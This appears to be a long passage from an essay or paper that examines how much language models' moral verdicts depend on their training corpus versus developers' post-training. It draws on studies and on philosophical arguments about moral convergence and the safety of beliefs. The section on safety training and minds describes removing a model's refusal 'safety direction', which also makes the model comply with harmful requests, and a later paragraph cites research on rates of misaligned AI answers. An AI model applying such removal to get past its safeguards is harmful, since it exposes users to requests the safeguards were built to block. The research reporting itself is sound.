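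There are more mundane explanations. The historical text for all nine centuries totals 38 gigabytes, or roughly 10 billion tokens, whereas Meta had pretrained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. A modern model, instructed to put old English into modern English, also cleaned up the old texts and may have softened some opinions. Qiu and colleagues concede that their models have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values, and later trained a second set in the hope of doing better.

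Cosine similarity also tends to make models look alike. The scores for moral foundations come from the probabilities of answers, which are never negative, and lists of positive numbers usually have high cosine similarity. If one model scores 0.9 for care and 0.6 for authority, and another scores 0.6 for care and 0.9 for authority, their similarity is 0.92 even though their priorities are reversed. We can't infer from *ProgressGym* that a model trained only on medieval text would have modern moral foundations. Models trained from scratch on old text are better suited to that question.

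### Fine-tuning on survey answers

A developer who wanted a model to reflect another population could train it on that population's answers. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tried this with World Values Survey data from twelve countries. Each training example contained a question, a respondent's answer, and a short description of the respondent, such as a 68-year-old Catholic man from Australia with traditional views. The 100,000 examples covered 15 questions, including one about divorce. Ziaei tested the models on six other questions, including whether homosexuality is justifiable and whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife.

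Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter model from 49.7% to 57.9%, meaning that it gave the respondent's exact answer more often. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have scored 52.6%. But the model's answers also became less varied. Ziaei measured this with the ratio

σ<sub>r</sub> = standard deviation of the model's answers ÷ standard deviation of the people's answers,

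which is 1 when the model's answers vary as much as people's do. It fell from 0.64 to 0.50. For Nigeria it ended at 0.11, compared with 0.70 to 0.87 for the WEIRD countries.

Training for accuracy conflicts with variety because it favours the majority's answer. Suppose 70% of a group of respondents call divorce justifiable and 30% don't, and nothing in their descriptions predicts who will say which. A model that always answers "justifiable" is right 70% of the time. A model that gives the two answers at random in their true proportions is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A model fine-tuned on Nigerian answers could therefore end up repeating the most common one and rarely reflect the views of Nigerians who disagree.

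Ziaei's models answered in the role of somebody else, so their better scores don't show that the models' own verdicts changed. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on survey answers alone is an ineffective way to adapt a model's values to a culture. Adding descriptions of what people consider acceptable in particular situations produced clearer differences between the adapted models. This makes sense, because a rating of 7 out of 10 for divorce doesn't show when or why people object to it. Ordinary prose includes these details, which is one reason to expect a whole corpus to influence verdicts more than a table of survey results.

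### When a model starts taking sides

Post-training usually begins with supervised tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning comes next and uses pairs of answers, with the better one labelled. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions through both stages. They started with four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters each. At intervals during training, they asked each model 550 questions on eleven topics, such as abortion and immigration, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, opposed or neutral.

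The choice of example answers made a large difference. WildChat is a dataset of people's conversations with GPT-3.5, and about 72% of its relevant examples were neutral. Tuning the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, and the full increase came within the first tenth of the training. Alpaca is a dataset of machine-written instructions and answers, and 67% of its relevant examples were supportive. Tuning the same base model on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 1 point and that of a supportive answer by 15 points. Both tuned models had the same pretraining corpus, so it can't explain why they differ. The people who compiled the datasets mainly wanted models to follow instructions, and any opinions on immigration were unintended.

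Preference tuning on two popular datasets usually changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, which is a little too strong, since one method raised supportive answers about climate change by 27 points. They trace the generally small effect to the data: the better and worse answers in a pair usually took the same side and differed in style. To test this, they built pairs for 9,453 prompts in which the two answers took opposite sides. With these pairs, a method called DPO strongly reinforced a stance that the model already favoured, and moved it partway towards one that it didn't. A method called PPO hardly changed the stances at all. PPO maximizes roughly

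average reward − β × divergence from the supervised model,

so a large β keeps the model close to the opinions it had after supervised tuning. When Bhatia and colleagues lowered β, the stances moved more.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found similar evidence in Gemini, a much larger model that is in public use. Most of its safety-relevant properties seem to come from the combination of pretraining and supervised tuning, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The researchers caution against extending this to other model families. The finding also concerns safety, which overlaps with morality but leaves out most of it.

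Supervised tuning can narrow a model's range of opinions as well as shift it. Ziaei gave the survey task to successive versions of one 70-billion-parameter model. The base version's answers varied 1.22 times as much as people's. Supervised tuning cut this ratio to 0.59 while raising accuracy by less than one point, and later training stages didn't restore the variety. A minority opinion can therefore be common in a model's corpus but rarely appear in the finished assistant's answers.

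### What pretraining contributes

Bhatia and colleagues compared the effects of different post-training on the same base models, so their results don't measure how much pretraining matters. Pretraining seems at least to supply the distinctions that moral verdicts rely on. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), Yu, Yi and colleagues compared seven base models with their post-trained versions. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and looked for a pattern that marked each of five moral themes: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. All seven base models already separated all five themes from mere breaches of convention. Post-training strengthened some of these patterns and weakened others. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the pattern for care became much more distinct, while in a Qwen model of similar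 size, all five became less distinct.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) and *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) both examined a 1-billion-parameter model during its first 36,000 steps of pretraining, and both found moral themes in its activations within the first 5,000 steps. The second study had only 16 test examples per theme, so its exact timings are unreliable.

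A model can distinguish disloyalty from bad manners without condemning either, so its distinctions and its verdicts could have different origins. But the two are connected. When Yu and colleagues artificially strengthened one of the patterns, the model's score for that theme on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire rose roughly in proportion. This happened in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and theme.

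On political questions, base models already have leanings that match their training text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied OLMo 3, whose pretraining and post-training data are both public. They classified the stances of sampled documents on eight policy issues and prompted the model on the same issues at each stage of training. The stances in the main pretraining corpus correlated with the base model's at 0.92, and those in the supervised-tuning data correlated with the tuned model's at 0.96.

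Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in both datasets, by 1.8 to 1 in the pretraining corpus and 6.3 to 1 in the supervised-tuning data. Because the two datasets lean the same way on every issue, it's impossible to tell from the correlations how much each contributed to the finished model. Eight issues is also a small sample. But Ceron and colleagues show that most of the model's opinions already leaned in their final direction before post-training.

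To isolate the effect of pretraining, researchers need to vary the pretraining text and keep post-training the same. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes such an experiment on AI behavior, in which some models had extra pretraining text about well-behaved AI and all models then went through identical post-training. The models with the extra text gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for models with ordinary, unfiltered text. So the effect of a difference in pretraining can still be large after post-training. The direction of the effect is harder to predict, because extra text about badly behaved AI also lowered the rate of misaligned answers, though by less. An equivalent test for moral verdicts would vary what the pretraining text says about spanking, for example, and then give every model the same post-training.

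### Safety training, God and other minds

Developers train assistants not to claim that they are conscious, partly because such claims can reinforce some users' delusions. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) investigated what else this training affects. The experiments used three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Earlier research had found a single direction in a model's activations that largely controls whether it refuses harmful requests. Kim and colleagues removed this "safety direction" and asked the models about minds and religion. In a separate test, they added another direction, which makes a model say it is conscious.

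| Question and scale | Ordinary model | Safety direction removed | Consciousness direction added | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a God? (−1 to 1) | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Is there life after death? (−1 to 1) | −0.73 | −0.07 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Do animals have minds? (0 to 10) | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Do chatbots have minds? (0 to 10) | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |

The researchers also used 95 questions from the General Social Survey, on religion, values, feelings, hope and freedom. Both interventions brought the models' answers closer to Americans' in all five areas. Adding the consciousness direction had the larger effect, and it changed the answers about values most.

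Removing a direction from a finished model differs from training one without safety data. The removal also makes the model comply with harmful requests, so it might just make the model more likely to answer yes. The answers about chatbots fit this explanation, since they moved well past the human average. Kim and colleagues do have some evidence for a more specific link between safety and minds. When they compared a base model with its tuned version, tuning had pushed the internal patterns for minds away from the pattern for safety, but had not done the same to patterns for physical traits such as durability.

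If the link is real, a developer can change a model's moral verdicts without intending to. Whether it is wrong to boil a lobster alive depends partly on whether the lobster can feel it. Training a chatbot to stop claiming feelings might therefore also make it more lenient about cruelty to animals, though Kim and colleagues didn't test such verdicts.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that post-training also has the side effect of shifting models towards darker beliefs about what the world is like. It is not known which stage causes the shift. The paper suggests training models separately on helpfulness data and harmlessness data, to see whether the harmlessness data contributes. It also found that extended self-dialogue moved models towards moral relativism, and that dialogue changed their worldviews more than a single prompt did. Nearly all the experiments described here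 score a model's first reply to a questionnaire, which may differ from what it would tell a user an hour into a conversation.

### Which counterfactual to test

It would be convenient to know what percentage of an assistant's morality comes from its corpus and what percentage from its developer. There may be no such number. Let P(C, T) be the probability that a model with corpus C and post-training T calls some act wrong, and suppose that two corpora and two kinds of post-training gave these invented results:

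| | Corpus C | Corpus D |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training T | 5% | 15% |
| Post-training U | 40% | 90% |

Changing the corpus shifts the result by 10 points under post-training T and by 50 points under post-training U. Changing the post-training shifts it by 35 points with corpus C and by 75 points with corpus D. The effect of each depends on the other, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the difference.

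The experiments run so far suggest that pretraining gives a model its moral distinctions and an initial leaning, and that supervised tuning strongly affects whether the finished assistant takes a side. Most of this evidence comes from models with 70 billion parameters or fewer. The leading companies put their models through much more post-training and rarely release the base versions, so outsiders can't check whether developers' choices have a larger effect on those models.

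This complicates the thought experiment about a differently moralized corpus. The definition of corpus dependence compares P(C, T) with P(D, T), holding post-training fixed. But a society that wrote D would also have produced the developers, the example answers and the raters. Suppose those developers would have chosen post-training U. Their model would then call the act wrong 90% of the time. An experimenter who changed only the corpus would get 15%, and might conclude that the verdict hardly depends on anyone's moral views.

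Sensitivity needs the same correction. To find out whether a model would still condemn smoking in a car with children if the smoke were harmless, we have to imagine both the text people would have written and the answers raters would have preferred.

The two sources of influence also overlap, because much post-training data comes from other models. GPT-3.5 wrote WildChat's neutral answers, and much of its neutrality probably came from OpenAI's own post-training. Models tuned on WildChat then pick up that neutrality. Chatbots' answers also end up on web pages, which are included in later pretraining corpora. To imagine a model from a society with a different morality, we would have to imagine different older models too.

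## Verdicts that stay the same when the corpus changes

Some moral verdicts seem much harder to change than those on spanking or interracial marriage. It is difficult to imagine a corpus that would lead a model to condemn a driver for stopping when a child steps into a crossing. If some verdicts would be the same on nearly any corpus that people could have written, then a model's verdicts don't all depend equally on its training text.

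The direct test would be to train models on the writing of societies that had little contact with one another, then look for verdicts that all the models share. Until someone does this on a useful scale, the evidence has to come from existing models, whose corpora overlap, and from human societies.

### Clear cases and disputed ones

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes MoralChoice, an early survey of 28 models. The survey used 1,367 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In the 687 easy scenarios, most annotators thought one action, such as stopping for a pedestrian, was clearly better. In the 680 hard ones, neither action was clearly better. The researchers asked each question in six forms and averaged the results.

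On the clear scenarios, most models strongly favoured the action that the annotators preferred. But in one of them, at least seven models strongly preferred dealing themselves better cards from the bottom of the deck, and in another, at least seven preferred taking a shortcut in a marathon. On the ambiguous scenarios, most models divided their answers between the two actions.

The models in this survey are now several generations old. The method also partly guaranteed the agreement. The researchers discarded scenarios that the annotators found ambiguous, most of the annotators were English speakers, and GPT-4, one of the 28 models, drafted the clear scenarios.

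A few of the larger models also had clear preferences in the ambiguous scenarios. GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2 made very similar choices (every pair correlated at 0.75 or more), while none of them correlated above 0.28 with any model in a cluster made up mostly of open models. All four strongly favoured refusing to help a terminally ill mother end her life. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that the cause is tuning on human preferences, which the open models had not undergone. If so, models can agree on a hard question because they were built in a similar way.

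Models agree much less about real quarrels. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave seven models 10,826 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models could blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.31 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and 0.13 between GPT-3.5 and Claude Haiku. When the questions were repeated, alpha between a model's own answers was 0.85 for GPT-4 and 0.89 for Claude Haiku, so randomness doesn't explain the disagreement between these two models.

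Much of the disagreement came from how readily each model blamed people. Llama 2 blamed the poster alone in 79% of cases, Claude Haiku in 8%. But when more models blamed the poster, a larger share of Reddit commenters had too. The models were apparently responding to some of the same features of each quarrel, but with different thresholds for blame.

More recent models agree widely on simpler questions. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, asked three American and two Chinese models for yes-or-no verdicts on 100 scenarios, and all five agreed on 79. They would have agreed on about six if each had tossed a coin. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed, which implies that about 15 had a single dissenter (a four-to-one split gives six agreeing pairs, and a three-to-two split gives four). The 100 scenarios include only 70 distinct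 dilemmas, because some are rewordings or change only details such as a person's race or age. We can't conclude that models have converged since the Reddit study, because yes-or-no questions leave less room for disagreement than a choice of five verdicts.

Models that agree on a verdict may still give different reasons from people. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared three leading models with a pool of five human annotators on 500 items. The models agreed with one another about 91% of the time and with the human majority 88% to 89% of the time. On some items, models and people also chose which of ten principles, such as harm or promise-keeping, made an act wrong. The researchers scored the overlap between two sets of chosen principles, A and B, as

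|A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|,

the number of principles in both sets divided by the number in either. For everyday wrongs, the average overlap was 0.42 between two people, 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69 between two of the leading models. The models' justifications were therefore much more alike than people's are, which suggests that they share something besides ordinary human morality.

### What human societies agree on

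People in very different societies also share some moral views. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for moral judgments of seven cooperative behaviors: helping family, helping one's group, returning favors, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing resources fairly and respecting property. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were favorable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where stealing openly could win admiration as a show of dominance. The accounts don't cover all seven behaviors for every society, so they show that societies almost never condemn these behaviors but don't show that every society praises them.

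These norms are also very general. People can praise helping their group while raiding the next village, or respect property while denying that foreigners own any. Views differ more once the question specifies who is affected. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) cites the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident and found systematic differences between cultures.

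A verdict's stability therefore depends partly on how general the question is. Models trained on almost any society's writing would probably condemn theft, but they might disagree about whether settlers who fence off a hunting ground are thieves. MoralChoice's scenarios test ten rules of the kind most societies share, including "do not kill" and "do not cheat". The twelve disputed acts were much more specific, and talkie-1930 and GPT-5.5 agreed on only two of them.

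### Four explanations of the agreement

Models might agree because they learned from the same text, because developers trained some of them on the outputs of others, because every lasting society needs certain norms, or because the shared verdicts are true. More than one of these explanations could be right. The table lists observations that would help distinguish them.

| Explanation | What we would expect to find | What would count against it |
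|---|---|---|
| Overlapping corpora | Models with separate corpora agree much less | Models trained only on old English, Polish or Chinese text agree just as much |
| Training on other models' outputs | Models share one another's oddities, and models from before chatbots became popular agree less | The older models agree just as much |
| Norms that every lasting society needs | Models with separate corpora agree about killing and theft within the group, and differ about outsiders, sex and worship | They also agree on norms that a society can do without |
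| Moral truth | Models with separate corpora agree even where a false norm would serve a society just as well | Their agreement stops at the norms that societies need |

Overlapping corpora must explain some of the agreement. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) attributes similar outputs across models partly to large shared collections of web pages, and partly to similar training objectives and overlapping post-training methods. The similar survey answers given by Chinese and American models fit this explanation.

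The period models could provide a better test, because Lüshi-1840's Classical Chinese corpus has almost no text in common with TypewriterLM's English one. If both models condemned breaking a promise to a friend, their agreement would be unlikely to come from shared text. Disagreement would be harder to interpret, because it might come from Lüshi-1840's small size. It has fewer than a billion parameters, and the smallest models were the least certain on MoralChoice's clear scenarios.

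Models can agree on clear cases without being trained on other models' outputs. Several of the open models in MoralChoice date from 2022, before chatbots' answers were common on the web, and the larger ones still mostly chose the action that the annotators preferred. Such training more plausibly explains why recent models give such similar reasons, though similar post-training could produce the same result. Researchers could test this by tuning copies of one base model on different assistants' answers and checking whether each copy gives the same reasons as the assistant it was tuned on.

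Separating the norms that societies need from moral truth is much harder. A society that praised killing one's neighbours at random would not last long enough to produce much of a corpus, so we would expect surviving texts to condemn such killing whether or not moral realism is true. Practices that benefit some people by harming others, and that a society can keep up for centuries, are more informative. Slavery is one example, and writers in slaveholding societies often defended or ignored it. We would expect their disagreement with modern writers if usefulness explained the shared norms. A realist can reply that people find it hard to see moral truths when they benefit from a wrong.

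If robust realism is right and moral facts have no effects, it's unclear how a verdict's truth could explain why models agree on it. Sterelny and Fraser hold that moral truths are truths about what enhances cooperation. If they're right, the last two explanations are largely the same.

Kirgis found that more capable models differ more from one another, and from Americans, than less capable models do. This counts against another expectation a realist might have, that models will agree more as they get better at reasoning. However, questionnaires about moral foundations don't test how well a model reasons.

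### Whether a model can reason its way beyond its corpus

A verdict can follow from what a culture already believes even if hardly anyone there accepts the verdict. In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery to their fellow Quakers, some of whom owned slaves. They appealed to a rule their readers already accepted, that we should treat others as we want to be treated. They also reminded their readers how afraid people at sea were of being captured by a Turkish ship and sold as slaves.

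Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, discusses this kind of argument as "consistency reasoning". Someone who condemns dogfighting but eats factory-farmed meat has to change one of these attitudes or find a morally relevant difference between the practices, but logic doesn't determine which. Defenders of slavery could answer the Germantown protest by claiming that Africans were different, and many made that claim.

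A model trained entirely on proslavery writing would probably still learn the Golden Rule, because proslavery writers repeated it in their sermons. To test whether such a model could reach the Germantown conclusion, researchers could remove every antislavery document from an old corpus, train a model on the rest, and ask it to compare slavery with the other principles it endorses. If the model condemned slavery, it would have used premises from its corpus to reach a verdict that the corpus didn't contain. The researchers would also have to prompt it with arguments for slavery, because a model that accepts whatever argument the prompt suggests hasn't reached its verdict by reasoning.

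Most research on models' moral abilities can't answer this question, because it scores verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviewed 69 papers and found that all but one tested verdicts and 75% compared them with a reference answer. A model could do well on such tests by reproducing common opinions. Only 48% of the papers asked for justifications.

MoReBench, a benchmark from 2025, tests reasoning more directly. Philosophers listed the criteria that a good analysis of each dilemma should meet, and an automated judge checked models' analyses against the lists. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by MINT, a research group on AI and moral philosophy, reports that models met 77.5% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5% of those about logical reasoning.

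Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the benchmark underrates the models. They asked models to write their own lists, and those by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule against being too specific. When GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote those criteria, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3, but both were among the models being scored, and another language model did the scoring.

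This shows that models can identify the considerations philosophers think relevant. Even a model with 3 billion parameters covered 81% of the philosophers' points. But it doesn't show that models can find considerations missing from their corpora, which probably contain a great deal of moral philosophy. Across 100 cases, eleven models' lists had 5,748 points that the philosophers' lists lacked, while the philosophers' lists had 2,542 that the models' lacked. However, 2,559 of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as whether an answer connects its reasoning to its conclusion. The philosophers had slightly more extra points about consequences, harm and benefit. Zhu and Lazar say that their results don't settle whether models reach judgments for the right sort of reasons.

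To criticize an accepted practice, one also has to notice what matters about it. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) found that six models did at least as well as lay people on published moral scenarios, which usually highlight the relevant facts. When the researchers wrote new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details, several models were significantly worse than people at identifying them. A slave trader's account book also records relevant facts without marking them as morally important.

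Models' moral verdicts can also be inconsistent, so one that stays the same when the corpus changes may still change with the prompt. *Incoherent by Design?* reports that several models, when told to follow a single ethical theory, gave inconsistent judgments on scenarios that differed only slightly. Zhu and Lazar cite Shaw and colleagues (2026), who found that irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

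Madur tested whether the same model answers differently when it reasons first. Turning reasoning on changed between 1% and 9% of a model's verdicts, and between 9% and 19% of its statements about which ethical theory it was applying. On the 21 disputed scenarios, the average number of pairs of models that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. This rise may not be due to reasoning, because Madur had selected those scenarios for disagreement without reasoning, and a second measurement would be likely to show more agreement anyway. Across the whole set, alpha rose only from 0.78 to 0.79. Some of the models also reasoned very little. Claude used an average of 33 tokens per question, or about two sentences.

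### Moral convergence over history

Human opinion has changed a great deal since 1688, and Michael Huemer argued in 2016 that the direction of the change is evidence for moral realism. In Hopster's summary of the argument, societies have moved over the centuries towards treating people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing needless violence. They abolished slavery, restricted torture, gave women the vote and adopted democracy. Huemer thinks it would be a strange coincidence if so many separate changes fit one moral outlook. He thinks the best explanation is that people can grasp moral truths through intuition, though bias often gets in the way. On his account, reformers who are slightly less biased than their neighbours persuade them, and later reformers build on that change.

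On this view, a difference between models trained on old and new text would often be a sign of progress. Huemer would also expect models trained on different societies' writing to agree more if the writing were recent. But Hopster, who thinks convergence is better explained without moral truths, would expect the same.

Hopster's main reply is that the changes were not independent. Campaigners against slavery often opposed racism too, and movements for racial and sexual equality borrowed each other's appeals to rights. Countries also influenced one another, as when their governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights after a war that had affected many of them. As societies became richer and traded more, they faced similar problems of cooperation and often adopted similar norms to solve them. Agreement between societies that copy one another is weak evidence of truth, as is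 agreement between models that share a corpus.

The history of abolition also fits Huemer's account poorly, according to Hopster. People had questioned the morality of slavery long before the campaign against it gained momentum. Hopster cites Pleasants (2010), who found that the campaign could succeed only once wage labour offered a competitive alternative. This helps explain when abolition happened, but it explains less well why some people, such as the Germantown settlers, thought slavery was wrong when there was no alternative.

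Huemer argues that to extend concern from one's own group to outsiders, a person must accept that there is no morally relevant difference between them, which isn't a truth of logic. Huemer thinks this comes from intuition. Hopster replies that people dislike inconsistency and learn from events such as the world wars which distinctions to stop drawing, but concedes that consistency alone could just as well make people less inclusive. The disagreement is then about whether people learned a moral truth from those events or only which norms prevent the kinds of suffering they already cared about.

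Leffler (2024), in *Contingency, sociality, and moral progress*, accepts that there has been moral progress but uses it against non-naturalist realism, the view that moral facts are objective, have no effects and are known through intuition. Earlier critics, most famously Sharon Street, argued that evolution shaped our moral attitudes without regard to such facts. Evolution is too slow to explain why attitudes to race changed within a few decades, so Leffler appeals to contingent influences in general, including upbringing, fashion and prejudice. The argument is a dilemma:

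1. Contingent influences have shaped our moral attitudes to a significant extent.
2. If those influences have no connection with the non-natural moral facts, they have almost certainly led us away from them.
3. If they do have a connection, they tend to give us knowledge of those facts, but no good explanation of moral progress is likely to work that way.
4. So either way, we don't know the non-natural moral facts.

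Leffler defends the third step by comparing explanations. If we say that trade made countries more peaceful by improving their people's opinions of one another, we can check whether peace followed trade. But saying that experts intuited a fact with no effects doesn't let us predict when they would do so or tell a discovery from a mistake. Leffler's conclusion is compatible with moral knowledge on other views, such as those on which moral facts are natural facts or depend on our attitudes.

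A non-naturalist could object to Leffler's definition of "contingent", which covers influences that may shape our attitudes without reliably connecting them to the moral facts. The first step of the argument therefore already contains much of the conclusion. Leffler also holds that almost any moral view could become fashionable. That is plausible for views about contraception or interracial marriage, but the 60 societies that Curry and colleagues studied almost never condemned returning favours or helping family. For norms like these, a non-naturalist can at least say that culture's influence is far from random, but would still need to explain why that influence should lead people towards the truth.

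## Safety: how easily the same training could have produced a false verdict

Suppose a model's verdict is that there is nothing wrong with marriage between people of different races, and suppose that this is true. The model may still have been lucky. If people had written different books, the same training might have produced the opposite verdict, much as the person with the stopped clock would have got the time wrong by looking a few minutes earlier. The safety condition turns this worry into an argument:

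1. The moral truth about the question does not depend on what anyone writes.
2. The corpus could easily have been different.
3. Training on the different corpus would have produced the opposite verdict.
4. That training would have used the same method.
5. So the same method could easily have produced a false verdict, and the actual verdict is unsafe even if it is true.

The safety argument keeps the moral truth fixed and varies the verdict, whereas the sensitivity argument varied the moral truth to see whether the verdict would follow. The safety argument therefore needs no impossible cases, and it doesn't matter whether moral facts cause anything. Philosophers have made similar arguments about people. Clarke-Doane and Baras quote Braddock, Mogensen and Sinnott-Armstrong (2012), who hold that different cultures used quite different moral systems to make their societies function, so the same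 process can easily produce divergent systems.

The simplest formula for safety, B(p) □→ p, can't express this argument because it requires only that p would be true if the model believed it. If a basic moral principle is true, it is true in every possible situation, so a verdict affirming it would pass automatically. Clarke-Doane and Baras use a definition that counts any false belief about whether p is true, including a denial of p. On that definition, if the model could easily have denied the principle, its verdict is unsafe, even though the principle could not have been false.

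A verdict that rests on ordinary facts can also be unsafe because those facts could easily have been different. The verdict about the dog left in a closed car on a hot afternoon is insensitive, but it is probably safe because cars rarely stay cool in such weather.

### How far away a different corpus is

Safety depends only on cases close to the actual one, and some changes to a model's training are much closer than others. The table orders these changes roughly from nearest to farthest.

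| Change | What would have had to go differently | Evidence about verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | A number generator starts from another value | Repeated fine-tuning, rarely on moral questions |
| Data filter | An engineer picks other examples or drops a source | Models tuned on different examples |
| Developer | Another company trains the model, on much the same web pages | Questionnaires given to finished models |
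| Main language | Most of the text comes from, say, Chinese or Arabic writers | Very little, because most studies change only the language of the question |
| Century | The authors lived a hundred years earlier | The twelve unfinished sentences |

A verdict can be unsafe even without retraining, because a model samples each answer from a distribution. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) collected repeated verdicts from four models on quarrels that people had described on Reddit. Small changes to the description often reversed a model's verdict if its verdicts had varied between samples, but tended not to if it had kept giving the same one. If a model calls an act wrong in 60% of samples and acceptable in 40%, it gives a false answer at least 40% of the time, whichever answer is true. Talkie-1930's verdicts on euthanasia and spanking were split in this way, so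 they are unsafe whatever we conclude about training corpora.

Random seeds set details of training such as the order in which a model sees its examples. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) post-trained three models in five ways on eleven mixtures of partisan data, repeating everything with three seeds. It suggests that one common method, GRPO, adds randomness of its own. The model generates answers during training and learns from their scores, so two runs on the same data can reward different answers. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) studied cognitive biases rather than moral verdicts. It found that the strength of a model's biases varied moderately between seeds, but averaging over three seeds preserved the overall pattern.

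*C-VARC* (2025) tuned two models on two sets of Chinese examples, which allows a direct comparison between changing the seed and changing the data. Both sets covered the same values and kinds of scenario, but one built its questions around concrete rules of conduct. These are the tuned models' scores on a Chinese test of moral judgment, with one figure for each seed.

| Model | Examples based on values alone | Examples based on concrete rules |
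|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82.2, 82.9, 84.2 | 85.6, 86.7, 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0, 52.7, 53.7 | 68.9, 64.3, 64.7 |

Changing only the seed moved the scores by 1 to 5 points. Changing the examples but keeping the seed moved them by 2 to 4 points for Qwen and 11 to 16 for Llama. If the test marks each answer right or wrong, a gap of 2 points means at least 2% of the answers differ, and possibly more, because gains and losses cancel out. None of the three studies repeated the pretraining with a new seed, which would cost far more.

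A nearby change in training can also have a large effect. Tuning on two different datasets gave Bhatia and colleagues' models very different stances on immigration, and an engineer could easily have picked either dataset.

Changing the developer's country has little effect on average. When Haslett and colleagues pooled all their prompts, a person's similarity to a model on the World Values Survey was only 0.008 higher if the developer came from that person's country. Individual companies' choices may matter more. Kirgis suggests that models may judge disloyalty leniently because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly. If so, a company that cared less about honesty would have produced a model with different verdicts on disloyalty.

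We know least about how the main language of the training text affects a model's moral verdicts. Farid and colleagues translated the questions but didn't change the training corpus, so their results don't show how a model would answer if most of its training text had come from Arabic or Hindi writers.

Changing the century of the training text has the largest effect. Talkie and GPT-5.5 gave opposite verdicts on ten of twelve acts. But this is also the most remote change, because most of the history since 1930 would have had to go differently for people in the 2020s to write what people wrote then. Possibilities that remote don't affect whether a verdict is safe, just as the possibility of being a brain in a vat doesn't. The most striking evidence that verdicts depend on the corpus may therefore matter least to safety, and a change of 2% between seeds may matter more.

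The more easily a case could have come about, the closer it is, even if it involves a very different corpus. Talkie's developers trained its web-based twin themselves, so they could easily have used a modern corpus for talkie, whereas OpenAI could not easily have released a general assistant trained only on books from before 1931. If the twin's verdicts turned out to be the opposite of talkie's, that would be a good reason to call talkie's verdicts unsafe, but a much weaker reason to call GPT-5.5's unsafe.

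Time raises a similar difficulty. Someone could plausibly have invented language models a few years earlier. But attitudes to race changed a great deal within a few decades, and philosophers have no rule for how many decades earlier would be too remote a possibility to matter.

Yakura and colleagues propose taking a model trained on text up to 1930 and continuing its training towards 1950 in two versions, one on text that includes the Second World War and one on text without it. Almost everything from those years mentions the war, so researchers would have to construct the second corpus, and Yakura and colleagues accept that neither version would represent a possible history. If both versions gave the same verdict on, say, women in high office, that would be some evidence that the verdict doesn't depend on a single event.

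### What ten disagreements imply

Talkie and GPT-5.5 gave 24 verdicts between them. On each of the ten disputed acts, at most one model is right, so at most 10 of those 20 verdicts are true. Both may be right about the other two acts, which adds at most 4. So at most 14 of the 24 verdicts are true, or 58%. For any two models that answer n questions and disagree on d of them,

largest possible share of true verdicts = (2n − d) ÷ 2n.

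This is an upper limit on the accuracy of the two models taken together. One model could be right about all twelve acts and the other about only two, and we couldn't tell from the formula which was which.

A method that was right 58% of the time would be barely better than tossing a coin. But that figure gives the two models equal weight, as if the same training were just as likely to produce either. Suppose instead that GPT-5.5 is right about all twelve acts, and that a share w of the nearby training runs would have produced a model like talkie and the rest a model like GPT-5.5. The share of true verdicts is then

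1 − (10/12)w.

This comes to 58% if w is 0.5, 92% if w is 0.1, and 99% if w is 0.01. The value of w expresses "easily" as a number, and the experiment provides no evidence about it.

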